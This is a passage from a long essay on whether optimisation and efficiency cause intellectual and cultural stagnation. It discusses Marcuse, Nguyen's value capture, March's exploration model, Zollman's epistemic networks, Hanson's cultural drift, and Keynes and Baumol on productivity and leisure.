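Kim Caspar Hecker's doctoral thesis in politics, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (2018), applies this argument to the research field that Bostrom founded. Hecker argues that existential risk researchers turn the future of humanity into a technological optimisation problem and judge it against the range of technological possibilities. Bostrom's definition of permanent stagnation fits this description well, because it measures a civilisation against technological maturity. Hecker also draws on Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders, who wrote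 about similar fears after the Second World War, and thinks researchers who know this history will see that they are less alone than they suppose.

If someone tries to protect Birch's gardens from competition by working out which world government would maximise the expected value of the future, she treats the gardens as one more quantity in her calculation and so thinks in the way Heidegger feared. The dangers may still be real, since an asteroid would kill the same number of people however astronomers thought about it. Hecker's point has more force against the list of futures that researchers count as failures, such as the contented society that stops at the technology of 1950.

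### Marcuse and the worker's complaint

Herbert Marcuse, who had studied with Heidegger, argued in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) that rich industrial societies weaken opposition by satisfying people. He thought that a worker who has a car and watches the same television programmes as his employer finds it hard to want a different society, or even to describe one.

Marcuse's best illustration comes from a study of Western Electric's Hawthorne works near Chicago. A worker complained that the piece rates on his job were too low. An interviewer learned that his wife was in hospital and that he was worried about the doctor's bills, so the researchers restated the complaint as a gap between one man's earnings and his expenses. The company could do something about that gap. But his original complaint was about the rates, which applied to everyone on the job, and nobody now had to consider whether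 he was right.

In what Marcuse called a one-dimensional society, every objection goes through this kind of translation. People can report faults that a manager could fix, but they can no longer step back and ask whether the whole arrangement is worth having. Marcuse said he wavered between thinking that such societies could hold back any fundamental change for the foreseeable future and thinking that forces existed which might break them open. He looked for those forces among outcasts and persecuted minorities, who shared least in the comfort. He also thought full automation could free people from most necessary labour if society used it for that.

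The problem with Marcuse's idea of false needs is that nothing people say today about their own lives could count against it. He thought powerful interests impose these needs on people, although satisfying them feels good. A woman's dislike of her suburban life would support him, but if she enjoys it, he can answer that somebody taught her to. He held that people must ultimately judge their own needs, but only once they are free to judge, and he thought they were not free yet.

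### How a ranking replaces a value

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) makes a much narrower claim. Value capture starts with a person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings, often an institution, present them with a simplified version of those values, usually a number. That version, exactly as given, comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life. Nguyen describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached the day's target.

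His main case is American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied in *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). Before *US News and World Report* began ranking them, applicants read about the schools, visited, and talked to people. Some schools trained corporate lawyers, others trained scholars, and others trained advocates for poor communities nearby, so an applicant had to think about what kind of lawyer she wanted to be.

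The magazine then put all the schools on one list. According to Nguyen, the formula depended most on incoming students' grades and test scores and on how many graduates found jobs. Suppose a school that exists to supply lawyers to rural counties has one place left and two applicants. One has excellent test scores and wants to work for a bank. The other has average scores and wants to return home to practise in a county with no lawyer. Admitting the second applicant would serve the school's mission, but admitting the first would do more for its ranking. Schools that kept to their missions fell in the rankings, then quickly lost donations and applicants. Espeland and Sauder report that most of these schools gave up their missions.

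So far this is mainly competitive selection. The administrators may have hated what they were doing, and Nguyen attributes their behaviour to perverse incentives. The students are his real example of value capture. Some had a practical reason to care about rank, because employers did. But according to Espeland and Sauder, a majority seemed to care about it directly, and took for granted that the point was to get into the "best" school on the list. The evidence comes partly from online discussions among applicants, who are probably keener on rankings than most. Even so, many students had skipped a decision that earlier applicants had to make.

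People can use a number without being captured by it. Someone who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy may count steps for a few months, then ask whether her body feels any better and try something else if it doesn't. The laboratory director, by contrast, has what Nguyen calls "application capture". She would truthfully say that she wants to understand yeast, but she judges her year by the number of papers and never checks whether that number reflects how much better she understands yeast.

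Nguyen doubts that a better number exists to solve this problem. He uses an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor ground, and a king could reward his soldiers fairly by giving each of them one hide. But only local people could tell how big a hide was in a given place. Officials in a distant capital preferred acres because they could check them, even though ten acres of marsh are worth less to a soldier than ten acres of good farmland. A large institution needs measures that strangers can apply the same way everywhere, so it has to leave out whatever only locals can judge.

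Goals that are easy to measure can crowd out others even when nobody imposes them. Nguyen joined colleagues across the humanities at his university to defend their departments from budget cuts. In his lightly fictionalised account, the group democratically chose to aim for 5 per cent more academic posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. He would also have liked to push for creative work and a wider range of intellectual interests, but a changing set of representatives could not have tracked either for years. He calls this loss of hard-to-count goals "value swamping".

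Nguyen gives several reasons why people take such numbers to heart. Numbers are familiar and easy to process, and people tend to trust what they process easily. Numbers also make it easy to justify oneself to strangers, and they bring some of the pleasure of a game, where everyone knows exactly what the goal is and how well they have done. The strongest evidence that people don't need a material incentive to care about such numbers comes from the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that governments worked hard to raise their rank although no reward depended on it, and largely ignored the long report explaining how crude the index was. Governments did have a small incentive, because ministers get bad press when their country drops ten places.

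Nguyen's case against value capture is practical. When he started rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He then began looking for elegant climbs to do with as much control as possible, and came home happy. He argues that people find out which values suit them by living with them and adjusting, and that those who adopt a ready-made value stop adjusting. He accepts that a shared value is sometimes worth adopting, as with carbon emissions or vaccination, where everyone needs the same target, but he sees little to gain from one in fitness, music or family life. He calls this "value federalism", after the way federal countries make some laws nationally and others locally. He is the most hopeful of these writers, because people can practise his proposal one decision at a time.

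Nguyen allows that a captured person can be wholehearted and energetic, like a businessman who cares only about money and loves his work. This case is difficult for Nguyen because boredom and dread are supposed to warn people that a value fits them badly, and the businessman feels neither. Nguyen can say that the businessman might have had a richer life if he had explored more. That is probably true of many people, but it is a guess about a life he didn't live, and it sounds a little like Marcuse.

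In *Science Under the Yoke of Value* (2026), Maurizio Borghi, Ivo De Gennaro and Gino Zaccaria draw on Heidegger to argue that scientists have put themselves under an "Evaluation Machinery" of scores for quality, impact and productivity. In their view, science has to stay open to changes in what counts as knowledge, and scores relieve scholars of asking what the scores are for. They treat this as a threat from inside science, unlike political or commercial pressure. Yet they also call scholars forced labourers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that scholars did this to themselves. Perhaps both descriptions are true, since professors sit on the panels that score other people, and a young researcher who ignored the scores would soon be out of a job.

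### Whether technology is to blame

Critics often accuse these writers of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. The charge mostly doesn't fit Weber, who began his account with religion and left its ending open. Ellul is more open to it. In *Confronting the Technological Society*, Samuel Matlack (2014) describes a conference where the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of an essay by Ellul but complained that Ellul made technology "a Frankenstein's monster". Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, thought Ellul's notion of technique was too broad.

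Both complaints apply to a case like Dutch roads. Engineers in the 1960s widened streets to carry more cars per hour, and by that measure the choice was automatic. In 1971 about 3,300 people died in Dutch traffic, more than 400 of them children. Parents blocked streets in protest, and over the following decades many towns slowed traffic and built cycle paths. The choice had been automatic, in Ellul's sense, only while everyone agreed on what to count. He could answer that planners now rank street designs by deaths and injuries, so technique still determines the choice. But if widening a road and narrowing it both confirm his theory, a town council can't use it to predict what will happen next.

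The breadth of Heidegger's theory led him to a worse claim in a 1949 lecture in Bremen, where he called mechanised farming "in essence the same" as the production of corpses in gas chambers. He had been a member of the Nazi party himself. Someone could believe everything he wrote about the Rhine and still think that a theory which puts a combine harvester and Auschwitz in the same category leaves out what people do with their machines.

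Critics call these writers romantic for comparing the present with a past that few people enjoyed. Ellul admired the Greeks of the classical period for holding technique back out of self-control, and he cited Archimedes, whose machine was to be destroyed once it had confirmed his calculations. He added that the Greeks despised manual labour because they had slaves to do it. The slaves in the silver mines at Laurion would probably have welcomed pumps. Still, if Ellul read the Greek case correctly, it counts against strict determinism, because a society that could have developed technique further chose not to.

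Wierzbicki, the engineer who divided the science-technology-industry loop in two, thinks the whole diagnosis misplaces the blame. He argues that people who make technology work more like artists, finding one possibility among many that nature offers, and are often fond of old machines. He instead blames the public's infatuation with technology, and gives mobile phones as a small example. Hardly anyone who bought one knew that the signals would make radio astronomy from the ground very difficult. He also holds social scientists partly responsible, because they educate the managers who sell technology, and he complains that a 55-paper anthology on the philosophy of technology had no paper by a technologist.

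Wierzbicki claims Heidegger as an ally and blames Marcuse for the idea of technology as an enslaving force. This is unfair to Marcuse, who had hopes for automation. Heidegger also supports Wierzbicki less than it appears. Wierzbicki quotes Heidegger's line about man posturing as lord of the earth, but an ellipsis replaces the words describing man as "precisely the one so threatened". The sentence before that line explains that man is about to become standing reserve himself. Heidegger also thought that people are most subject to technology when they regard it as neutral, and Wierzbicki comes close to doing so when he separates technology from its use.

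On the main point, though, Wierzbicki and Nguyen nearly agree. Fitbit's designers chose to present steps as a score because scores motivate people, and they had no way to measure an evening with friends. Someone can still use a Fitbit just to collect data, and it doesn't force anyone to miss the opera. The infatuation is social, as Wierzbicki says, but the product's design makes one kind of infatuation much easier than others.

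### What would count against the view

Nguyen's version is the easiest to test. Researchers could study applicants with offers from two law schools that had equal job prospects, where the lower-ranked school better suited their stated interests. If most chose that school, value capture would be much weaker than he believes. Researchers could also follow people who start using a metric and see how many drop it when it stops being useful to them. Some captured institutions have already rejected a ranking. In November 2022, Yale Law School, which *US News* had always ranked first, stopped supplying data for the ranking, and Harvard and dozens of others followed. Yale's dean objected that the formula penalised schools for supporting public-interest careers. After three decades of rankings, she could still appeal to a value other than rank, though this was easier for Yale than for a school in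 ninetieth place.

The older and broader claim is that people in efficient societies lose the ability to defend anything on grounds other than efficiency. If a rich industrial country openly gives up output without justifying the choice as efficient, that should count against the claim. Germany's constitution protects Sunday as a day of rest and "spiritual improvement". In 2009 the Constitutional Court ruled against a Berlin law that let shops open on all four Sundays of Advent, citing worship and the value of a day that people have free together. Everyone in court knew that the shops would have made money on those Sundays. The case would have supported Ellul's claim better if the churches and trade unions had been able to defend Sunday only by showing that rested staff sell more.

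## The view that a fully optimised system stops discovering

The laboratory director may have been wrong to drop the yeast project even by her own standard, since it might have led to later papers. The harm from cuts like this does not show at first, because her staff still have earlier discoveries to work on. On this view, thorough optimisation eventually fails even to raise output.

### Radio waves and coloured dyes

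In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939), Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study, recalled a conversation with George Eastman, the founder of Kodak. Eastman wanted to spend his fortune on teaching useful subjects, so Flexner asked him who was the most useful scientist in the world. Eastman named the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi, and Flexner replied that Marconi's contribution to radio was "practically negligible".

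Flexner gave the credit for radio to James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out in the 1860s how electric and magnetic fields behave, and to Heinrich Hertz, who produced and detected the waves that Maxwell's theory predicted. Neither man was looking for a practical use. Flexner thought that once their work existed, some clever technician was bound to build a radio.

Another of Flexner's examples is Paul Ehrlich, who at seventeen was a student in Strasbourg and spent his time at a table spattered with dyes. When his anatomy professor asked what he was doing, Ehrlich said he was just trying things out, and the professor told him to carry on. Dyes like those later let doctors tell different bacteria and blood cells apart under a microscope.

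Flexner accepted that not all research would prove useful, and that leaving scientists alone would "waste some precious dollars" and set free some harmless cranks. According to the magazine Panorama, he retold the Eastman story at the opening of the drug maker Squibb's research institute. His advice to a company that needed products was that curiosity is more likely to help people the less scientists have to justify it day by day.

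Flexner chose his examples because they succeeded. A funder would also need to know, for every student like Ehrlich, how many others experimented as freely and discovered nothing. Flexner argued that Marconi was replaceable, and the same seems true of Maxwell, since the Danish physicist Ludvig Lorenz independently proposed in 1867 that light was electrical. But Lorenz was doing the same kind of work as Maxwell, and a society that refused to fund it would have lost both men's discoveries.

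The line between curiosity and use was also less clear than Flexner suggested. In the 1860s Maxwell served on a committee that set standards of electrical measurement, which telegraph engineers badly needed. Carnot had started from a practical question about engines and arrived at a law of nature. These cases support the weaker claim that practical problems can lead to basic science if someone has time to pursue them beyond the point where the work is profitable.

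### Science for its own sake

In *What is the Value of Science?*, the philosopher of science C. Ulises Moulines (2021) rejects any defence of science based on its uses. He calls the habit of valuing science for the technology it yields "technologism", and traces it to Francis Bacon. In his view, science is worth having because it gives people well-founded knowledge of what exists, and Maxwell's theory is no more valuable than Einstein's general theory of relativity merely because Maxwell's led to radio.

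Moulines lists discoveries with little or no practical use. Nineteenth-century philologists showed that most European languages and many Indian ones descend from a single lost language, and nobody has built anything with that knowledge. General relativity had no practical use for about eighty years, and then only a minor one in satellite navigation. Physicists completed the main theory of particle physics in the 1960s and still have no technology based on it.

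These examples support Moulines's argument more than Flexner's. If the lost language never has a use, a director who refuses to pay for its study loses nothing by her own measure. Kurt Gödel's theorems of 1930 and 1931 support Flexner better. Moulines calls them irrelevant to technology, although he grants that similar methods led to Turing machines, the abstract model of a computer. Alan Turing described those machines in 1936 while answering a question about the limits of mathematical proof. A funder who refused work like Gödel's in 1931 could hardly have gone on to pay for Turing's.

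Moulines believes the damage has already happened. He says no discovery since about 1966, a date he admits is arbitrary, compares with relativity, quantum mechanics or the structure of DNA. Besides technologism, he blames ruthless competition among scientists for publications and citations, which makes young researchers avoid hard problems. A young biologist who took two decades to publish, as Darwin did, would now have no job.

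In 1996 the science writer John Horgan explained the same apparent slowdown differently, arguing that some sciences had already found their basic laws and that the remaining problems might be too hard for human minds. Moulines answers that fields as different as mathematics and psychology are unlikely to have reached their limits in the same few decades, so a shared social cause is more plausible.

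That reasoning is good if the slowdown is real. But people often take decades to recognise a great discovery, so the recent past would look stagnant in every field. Moulines's list is also questionable. He dates geologists' acceptance that continents move to soon after the Second World War, but most accepted it only in the late 1960s, when geophysicists worked out the theory of plate tectonics. In 1977 Carl Woese found a whole domain of microbes that biologists had mistaken for bacteria, and in 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Someone could rank these discoveries below relativity, but Moulines gives no measure for ranking them, and studies of research output are better evidence than a list of great names.

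### March's fast and slow learners

Flexner and Moulines argue from cases, whereas the organisation theorist James March, in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), used a small computer model to show how an organisation could lose knowledge by learning efficiently.

In the model, reality consists of 30 questions, and the right answer to each is either 1 or −1. The organisation's fifty members start with a random mixture of right answers, wrong answers and blanks. The organisation also has a "code", roughly a handbook of its official beliefs, which starts blank. In each round, the members and the handbook learn from each other.

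Where the handbook has an answer that differs from a member's, the member adopts it with probability p₁. The handbook changes only in response to members whose total scores are higher than its own. On each question, let k be the number of these members who disagree with the handbook minus the number who agree. If k is positive, the handbook changes to their majority answer with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)^k. If p₂ is 0.5 and k is 3, that probability is 87.5 per cent. The rounds continue until everyone agrees with the handbook.

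When members learn quickly (a high p₁), average knowledge rises fast in early rounds but levels off lower than when they learn slowly. Suppose the handbook is wrong about one question and fifteen members have the right answer. If p₁ is 0.9 and the handbook does not change, one or two of them will probably still have it after one round, and most likely none after two. If p₁ is 0.1, about twelve will still have it after two rounds. This leaves more time for their answer to enter the handbook, provided they score well overall. March found the highest final knowledge when members learned slowly from the handbook and the handbook was updated quickly from the best-scoring members.

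He also tried mixing fast and slow learners. The mixed group learned more than a group in which everyone learned at the mixed group's average speed. Most of the improvement came from the slow learners, because they preserved unusual answers, but the fast learners benefited most. An organisation that promoted members for their current scores would therefore tend to promote the fast learners, and might gradually lose the slow ones it was learning from.

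New recruits can partly make up for this. On average they know less than the people they replace, but they bring answers that everyone else has dropped. In March's model, moderate staff turnover raises knowledge if members learn quickly and lowers it if they learn slowly. Turnover matters more when reality changes, because without it members come to agree with one another and cannot adjust as their shared answers go out of date.

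The result depends on some severe assumptions. Members cannot test their answers by experiment, and new answers come only from recruits, so without recruits a wrong answer that everyone shares is never corrected. A real laboratory can run experiments, which gives it ways to recover from early agreement that March's organisation lacks. The model also assumes that updates to the handbook come from better-informed members, whom real managers often fail to identify.

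*Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later paper built on March's original code, stresses that a well-organised group can learn where isolated individuals cannot, so the model is not a case against organisation either. Members in March's model need the handbook, but they do best when they don't believe it too quickly.

March's article also models competitors who care only about coming first. Suppose that most laboratories' best work in a year scores 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. One laboratory trains its staff in standard methods, which raises its average to 105 and cuts its standard deviation to 5. It beats a single rival about two times in three. Against a hundred rivals it comes first less than once in a thousand years, compared with about once in a hundred years for an untrained laboratory, because the training makes extraordinary results rarer as well as bad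 ones. So competition can reward exploration if only the best result counts, while a funder who pays by the paper rewards a higher average.

### Scientists who share everything

The philosopher Kevin Zollman found a similar effect among scientists who all want the truth and have no handbook. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), he adapted an economic model in which people choose between an established method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist uses whichever method she thinks is better, then applies the rules of probability to revise her beliefs in light of her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.

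Suppose the old treatment cures 50 patients in 100 and the new one would cure 51 on average. In a trial of 100 patients, the new treatment will by chance cure fewer than 50 about 38 per cent of the time. If every scientist sees the same run of unlucky trials, they may all go back to the old treatment. Nobody then collects more data on the new one, so the mistake becomes permanent. If each scientist hears from only two neighbours, those results spread more slowly, and somebody is more likely to keep trying the new treatment until its advantage shows. Zollman found that sparsely connected groups took longer to agree but more often agreed on the better method.

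He later used stomach ulcers as an example. Some doctors had suspected that bacteria caused them, but in 1954 Eddy Palmer examined biopsies from more than a thousand patients and found none, because he had used a stain that showed these bacteria poorly. Most researchers then dropped the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and won a Nobel prize for it in 2005. Perhaps someone would have found the bacteria sooner if fewer people had read Palmer's paper.

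In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman showed that very stubborn scientists can also keep an unpopular option alive. But a group that is both stubborn and poorly connected may go on disagreeing long after the evidence is clear, so he did not recommend keeping scientists apart for ever.

Later work has weakened the result. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, tests the model under a wider range of conditions. Limited communication helped noticeably only when the problem was hard, meaning that the two methods were almost equally effective, the trials were small or there were few scientists. In easier cases a fully connected group was just as reliable, and faster. The advantage of sparse networks also largely disappeared when Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja changed some assumptions, for instance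 by letting scientists stick with a method for a while before abandoning it.

Some evidence comes from real people. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) had groups of six try to develop remedies for an imaginary virus by combining ingredients. The best remedies required discoveries from two separate lines of work. Groups whose members could see everyone's results tended to converge on one line, while partly connected groups more often pursued both and combined them. The experimenters built this requirement into the task, and not every scientific problem has it, but a funder usually cannot tell in advance which ones do.

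### Civilisations that stop

Nielsen considers stagnation on the much larger scale of a "supercivilisation", one that is very old, large and powerful. Such a civilisation might grow along an S-shaped curve, as a species does when it fills its habitat, and stop when it had used all the matter and energy it could reach in its galaxy. Efficiency might bring that plateau sooner but would not cause it. He also describes Carl Sagan and William Newman's idea that practically immortal people might avoid dangerous journeys and settle into a society committed to staying as it was.

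Nielsen calls partly stagnant civilisations "suboptimal", including the one that spreads through space after its science has stopped. Engineering skill can grow for a long time without new science, as it did among ancient builders who raised monuments using techniques that are now lost. A civilisation with roughly our science could spread slowly across the galaxy by waiting for other stars to drift close. Its engineers would know far more than ours about living in space, though its physicists might know nothing new. Its industry would still be growing, but the loop between science, technology and industry would have broken.

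Nielsen doubts that a scientifically capable civilisation would stay stagnant. Even one confined to its own planetary system could make other planets habitable and watch life, and eventually intelligence, develop on them. He thinks so much new knowledge would almost certainly change a civilisation that had grown powerful through science.

His argument assumes that someone would choose to make these observations and that others would act on the results. A director with annual targets would cut a project that reports back after a million years. Nielsen's discussion of space travel offers a partial answer. He expects an automated industry in space to be so productive that people could build starships without giving up consumer goods. He also points out that if only one per cent of seven billion people wanted to explore, there would be seventy million explorers. Stagnation would then happen only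 if nearly everyone lost interest or some authority stopped the minority who hadn't.

### Too few cultures

Since 2023, Hanson has argued that the world is already losing the variety it needs to correct its mistakes, a problem he calls cultural drift. A few centuries ago, people lived in many small cultures with different rules about marriage, children, work and authority. Most lived close to subsistence, and a culture that adopted a harmful rule could starve, lose a war or join its neighbours. These cultures have since merged into nations, and educated people across the world increasingly share one set of norms. Wealth and peace also let a society keep a harmful norm for much longer.

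Hanson thinks selection still improves business practices, because a firm that adopts a bad accounting method can fail while its competitors survive. But one firm cannot easily have its own norms about when people should marry. Those norms keep changing, for example through fashion and political campaigns, and there are now few separate cultures in which to see whether a change works. His main evidence is the fall in birth rates in rich and poor countries alike. If the fall continues, he expects that the world's population will shrink, innovation will nearly stop, and small religious groups with many children may eventually replace the present culture.

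In *Civs Rot*, Hanson looks for the same pattern in past civilisations. He compares the years just before and just after a civilisation's peak. Its wealth and size were about the same in both periods, but growth had turned into decline. He infers that something else must have worsened, and calls it "culture". He uses the word loosely, since a change in climate, a new disease or a stronger neighbour would also fit. Unlike past civilisations, a single world culture would have no rivals ready to take over.

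Hanson judges a culture by whether it survives and grows, so he has to count widespread contraception as a failure if it shrinks the population. Many people who use it would disagree, but someone can reject his standard and still worry about his mechanism. If Alder and Birch ran their schools differently, parents could compare the results. Once both towns adopt the same system, a bad idea about teaching harms every child in the valley, and parents have no school with a different system to compare it with.

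Hanson blames too little competition, which can be consistent with the fear that competition will remove whatever is unprofitable. A hundred laboratories competing under one funder's rules become more alike. But if a hundred funders with different rules compete, each can protect something that the others would cut, and people can see which rules produced good science. This variety disappears again if the funders start copying whichever one reports the most papers.

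### Whether a good optimiser would explore

Defenders of efficiency reply that if exploration produces later advances, then cutting it is inefficient, and a good optimiser would fund it. On this view, the director was short-sighted, because her own goal of producing more papers was a reason to keep the yeast project.

The reply is right in principle. Suppose the laboratory has dependable work that yields 1 unit of output a year. It could instead spend a year on a project with a 10 per cent chance of success. Success would bring 3 units a year from the start, and after a failure the laboratory would return to its old work. The trial lowers expected output by 0.7 units in the first year and raises it by 0.2 units in every later year. It therefore increases total expected output if the director plans at least five years ahead. If her grant lasts three years, she will correctly calculate that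 the trial would reduce her expected output over that period, and she will reject it.

But the answer depends heavily on the chance of success and on how much of the gain the laboratory keeps after rivals copy its discovery.

| Chance of success | Share of the later gain kept | Years ahead the director must plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | 5 |
| 10% | A quarter | More than 15 |
| 1% | All | 50 |
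| 1% | A quarter | More than 195 |

These invented figures assume that the director knows the chance of success. With the yeast, she doesn't know whether it is 10 per cent or 1 per cent, and she would learn little about it from two years without a result. She can estimate the chance if the success rates of many similar projects are on record. Drug companies do this when they decide how many compounds to test, but nobody had a record of past projects like Maxwell's.

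March thought that organisations neglect exploration partly because its returns are less certain than those of exploitation, arrive later, and often appear in another part of the organisation. Each success at familiar work also makes that work look more attractive. *The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) describes the opposite trap too, in which an organisation tries a new idea, fails, replaces it with another before anyone has learned to use the first, and fails again. More exploration is therefore not always better, and Flexner's essay gives a funder no way to tell how much is enough.

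Competition can force a laboratory to close before it benefits from a long horizon. In the example, the laboratory loses 0.7 units of expected output in the first year by exploring. If its funder renews grants by ranking laboratories on that year's output, it may close before it sees the later gains. Rivals that never explored can then use whatever it published. Every director might therefore favour exploration but leave it to someone else, as the fish farmers did with their filters.

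Organisations with less to fear from rivals have sometimes been better at discovery. Bell Labs belonged to AT&T, which had a near-monopoly on American telephone service until 1984. Its researchers invented the transistor in 1947, and two of them detected radiation left over from the Big Bang while trying to remove noise from an antenna. AT&T could wait for results and pass the cost on to telephone customers, who had little choice about paying. But many other monopolies have made little effort, so protection from competition doesn't guarantee good research.

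The manufacturer 3M had long let its technical staff spend 15 per cent of their time on their own projects. In 2001 a new chief executive introduced Six Sigma, a method for removing variation and waste from a process, and extended it to the research laboratories. Profits rose, but *BusinessWeek* reported in 2007 that the share of sales from products less than five years old had fallen from a third to a quarter, and that the next chief executive had relaxed the system for researchers. Other things changed at 3M in those years, so the figures don't prove that Six Sigma caused the decline. But the company was counting its new products, so its managers could see the decline and respond to it.

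Public funders and foundations can plan further ahead than most firms, and they can pay for discoveries that rivals will copy. But if one committee decides which long shots to fund, they will all reflect its idea of what is promising, and a mistake like Palmer's could end a line of work everywhere. Zollman's and Hanson's arguments both support dividing the money among committees that decide independently, even though different committees will sometimes fund the same experiment.

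None of this would satisfy Moulines. An optimiser with perfect foresight would have funded Maxwell early and generously, but it would not have funded research into the lost ancestor of the European languages, because that research was never going to earn anything.

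## The view that efficiency gives people more room to live

Defenders of efficiency argue that someone who can earn a living in fifteen hours a week has time to study a lost language without a funder. In 1786 William Jones, a British judge in Calcutta, suggested that Sanskrit, Greek and Latin had all come from one such language. He worked on the idea unpaid, when his court wasn't sitting. Few other people in Bengal or Britain had time for anything like that, because they spent most of their waking hours growing food, spinning thread and keeping a fire going.

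### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

The economist John Maynard Keynes gave this argument its best-known form in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He wrote it during a slump, when many people thought the growth of the previous century was over. Keynes blamed part of the unemployment on firms learning to save labour faster than anyone could find new uses for it, and he expected the problem to be temporary.

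Keynes based his long-run optimism on compound interest. Elizabeth I invested about £40,000 of her share of the treasure that Francis Drake stole from Spain in 1580. Keynes calculated that at 3¼ per cent a year it would have grown to £4 billion by 1930, roughly the value of all Britain's foreign investments. (The correct figure is nearer £3 billion, but this hardly affects his point.) He predicted that people in advanced countries would be four to eight times better off within a century, which requires annual growth of 1.4 to 2.1 per cent. Average incomes in Britain and the United States have already reached that four- to eightfold range.

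Keynes divided human needs into absolute needs, such as food, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which people feel only because meeting them puts them above their neighbours. He accepted that relative needs might have no limit, but he expected people to turn to things other than getting richer once they had met their absolute needs. He thought most would still want a little work to feel content, so he suggested sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts, or a fifteen-hour week.

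Keynes's fifteen-hour week has not arrived, and relative needs may be one reason. Suppose a hundred families want the ten houses nearest a good school. If they all become eight times richer, the ten richest can still outbid the rest, at roughly eight times the old price. A family that uses its gains to work less falls behind the others in the bidding. Keynes saw that such needs might be insatiable, but he said little about how many hours people would work to satisfy them.

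Keynes shared some of Weber's worry about habit. He described a "purposive" man who cares more about the distant results of what he does than about the thing itself. This man loves his cat only for its kittens, and the kittens only for theirs. Keynes hoped people would one day regard the love of money as a kind of illness and would again "value ends above means and prefer the good to the useful". But he wanted them to wait at least another hundred years, because avarice was still needed to build up capital. By then, people would have learned avarice from their parents and grandparents, which would make it hard to give up. The laboratory director with a guaranteed budget had the same difficulty when she tried to think of a reason for the Friday seminar.

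### Marx and the hours saved

Karl Marx had reached a similar conclusion from very different politics. He was fond of the idea, from an anonymous 1821 pamphlet, that a nation is really rich when its people work six hours a day instead of twelve. In *Capital Vol. III*, which Friedrich Engels published from Marx's manuscripts in 1894, he showed how this could happen. He called the time workers need to produce their own living "necessary labour" and the rest "surplus labour". A twelve-hour day might consist of nine hours of necessary labour and three of surplus labour. If workers become three times as productive and their standard of living stays the same, necessary labour falls to three hours. With surplus labour still at three hours, the working day falls to six.

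Marx thought the "realm of freedom" begins only where people no longer have to work out of necessity. There they can develop their abilities as "an end in itself", and a shorter working day is the basic condition for this. He did not expect necessary work to disappear, since people will always need to produce things and their wants grow as they develop. He hoped they would run production together, with the least effort and in conditions worthy of human beings. Saving effort can conflict with providing good conditions, since a faster assembly line may save an hour a day but make the remaining hours miserable.

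In Marx's arithmetic, higher productivity does not by itself shorten the working day. The employer could keep it at twelve hours, with three of necessary labour and nine of surplus, and keep the extra output. *Capital Volume One* recounts at length how English workers got shorter hours through a struggle that led to the Factory Acts of 1833 to 1864. In textile mills, where machines had already raised output enormously, women and young people got a ten-hour day only after Parliament passed a law in 1847.

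Critics of the optimistic view argue from cases like this that higher productivity made shorter days possible, but workers got them because employers needed their labour and because they could organise, strike and eventually vote. Both higher productivity and bargaining power seem necessary. Weavers in 1700, however united, could not have struck for a six-hour day without going hungry. Robert Skidelsky, Keynes's biographer, argues in Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* that hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then. If he is right, Keynes's mistake was about who would receive the gains.

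The same issue becomes more serious if machines can do every job. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, accepts that wages rose during two centuries of automation, but argues that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do any work a person can do, might break the pattern. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, still expect most people to become much better off, with far more goods and services to choose from, because people earn income from investments as well as wages. They published the essay through Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, so they have an interest in the conclusion. People with shares could live as the essay describes, but those without any would face the loss of leverage that Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment.

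### Why the string quartet gets dearer

Even people who get richer may find that what they enjoy most keeps getting more expensive. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained why in *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma* (1966). A Beethoven quartet still takes four players as many minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's time, while factories make more goods per hour every decade. Musicians' pay has to rise roughly as fast as factory pay, or there would soon be few musicians, so concert prices rise relative to the price of goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

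Suppose a town has 10,000 hours of work to spend each month on shirts and concerts, and everyone earns the same hourly wage. Each concert takes 40 hours, including rehearsals. New machines then let a shirt worker make four shirts an hour instead of one.

| | Before the machines | After the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a concert, in shirts | 40 | 160 |
| Concerts a month | 10 | 20 |
| Hours spent on concerts | 400 | 800 |
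| Shirts a month | 9,600 | 36,800 |

A concert now costs four times as many shirts as before, yet the town has twice as many concerts and nearly four times as many shirts. With an audience of eighty, a ticket still costs each person half an hour's pay. The town can still afford its concert hall, but a councillor who noticed only that the price of concerts had quadrupled might close it as unaffordable. Baumol later made the same point about schools and hospitals, whose rising costs frighten governments that are richer than ever.

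Two things can spoil this result. First, if a listener's wage stays at one shirt an hour while everyone else's rises to four, her ticket costs her two hours' pay instead of half an hour's. The second problem is the listener's own time, which the Swedish economist Staffan Burenstam Linder discussed in *The Harried Leisure Class* (1970). Nobody can listen to a quartet faster. A listener who went to a two-hour concert used to give up the chance to earn two shirts, and now he gives up the chance to earn eight. He might work that evening because it pays so well, or go to the concert because he has plenty of shirts already. Weber's mower would have gone to the concert, but economic theory alone doesn't settle whether most people would do the same.

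### Growth as protection

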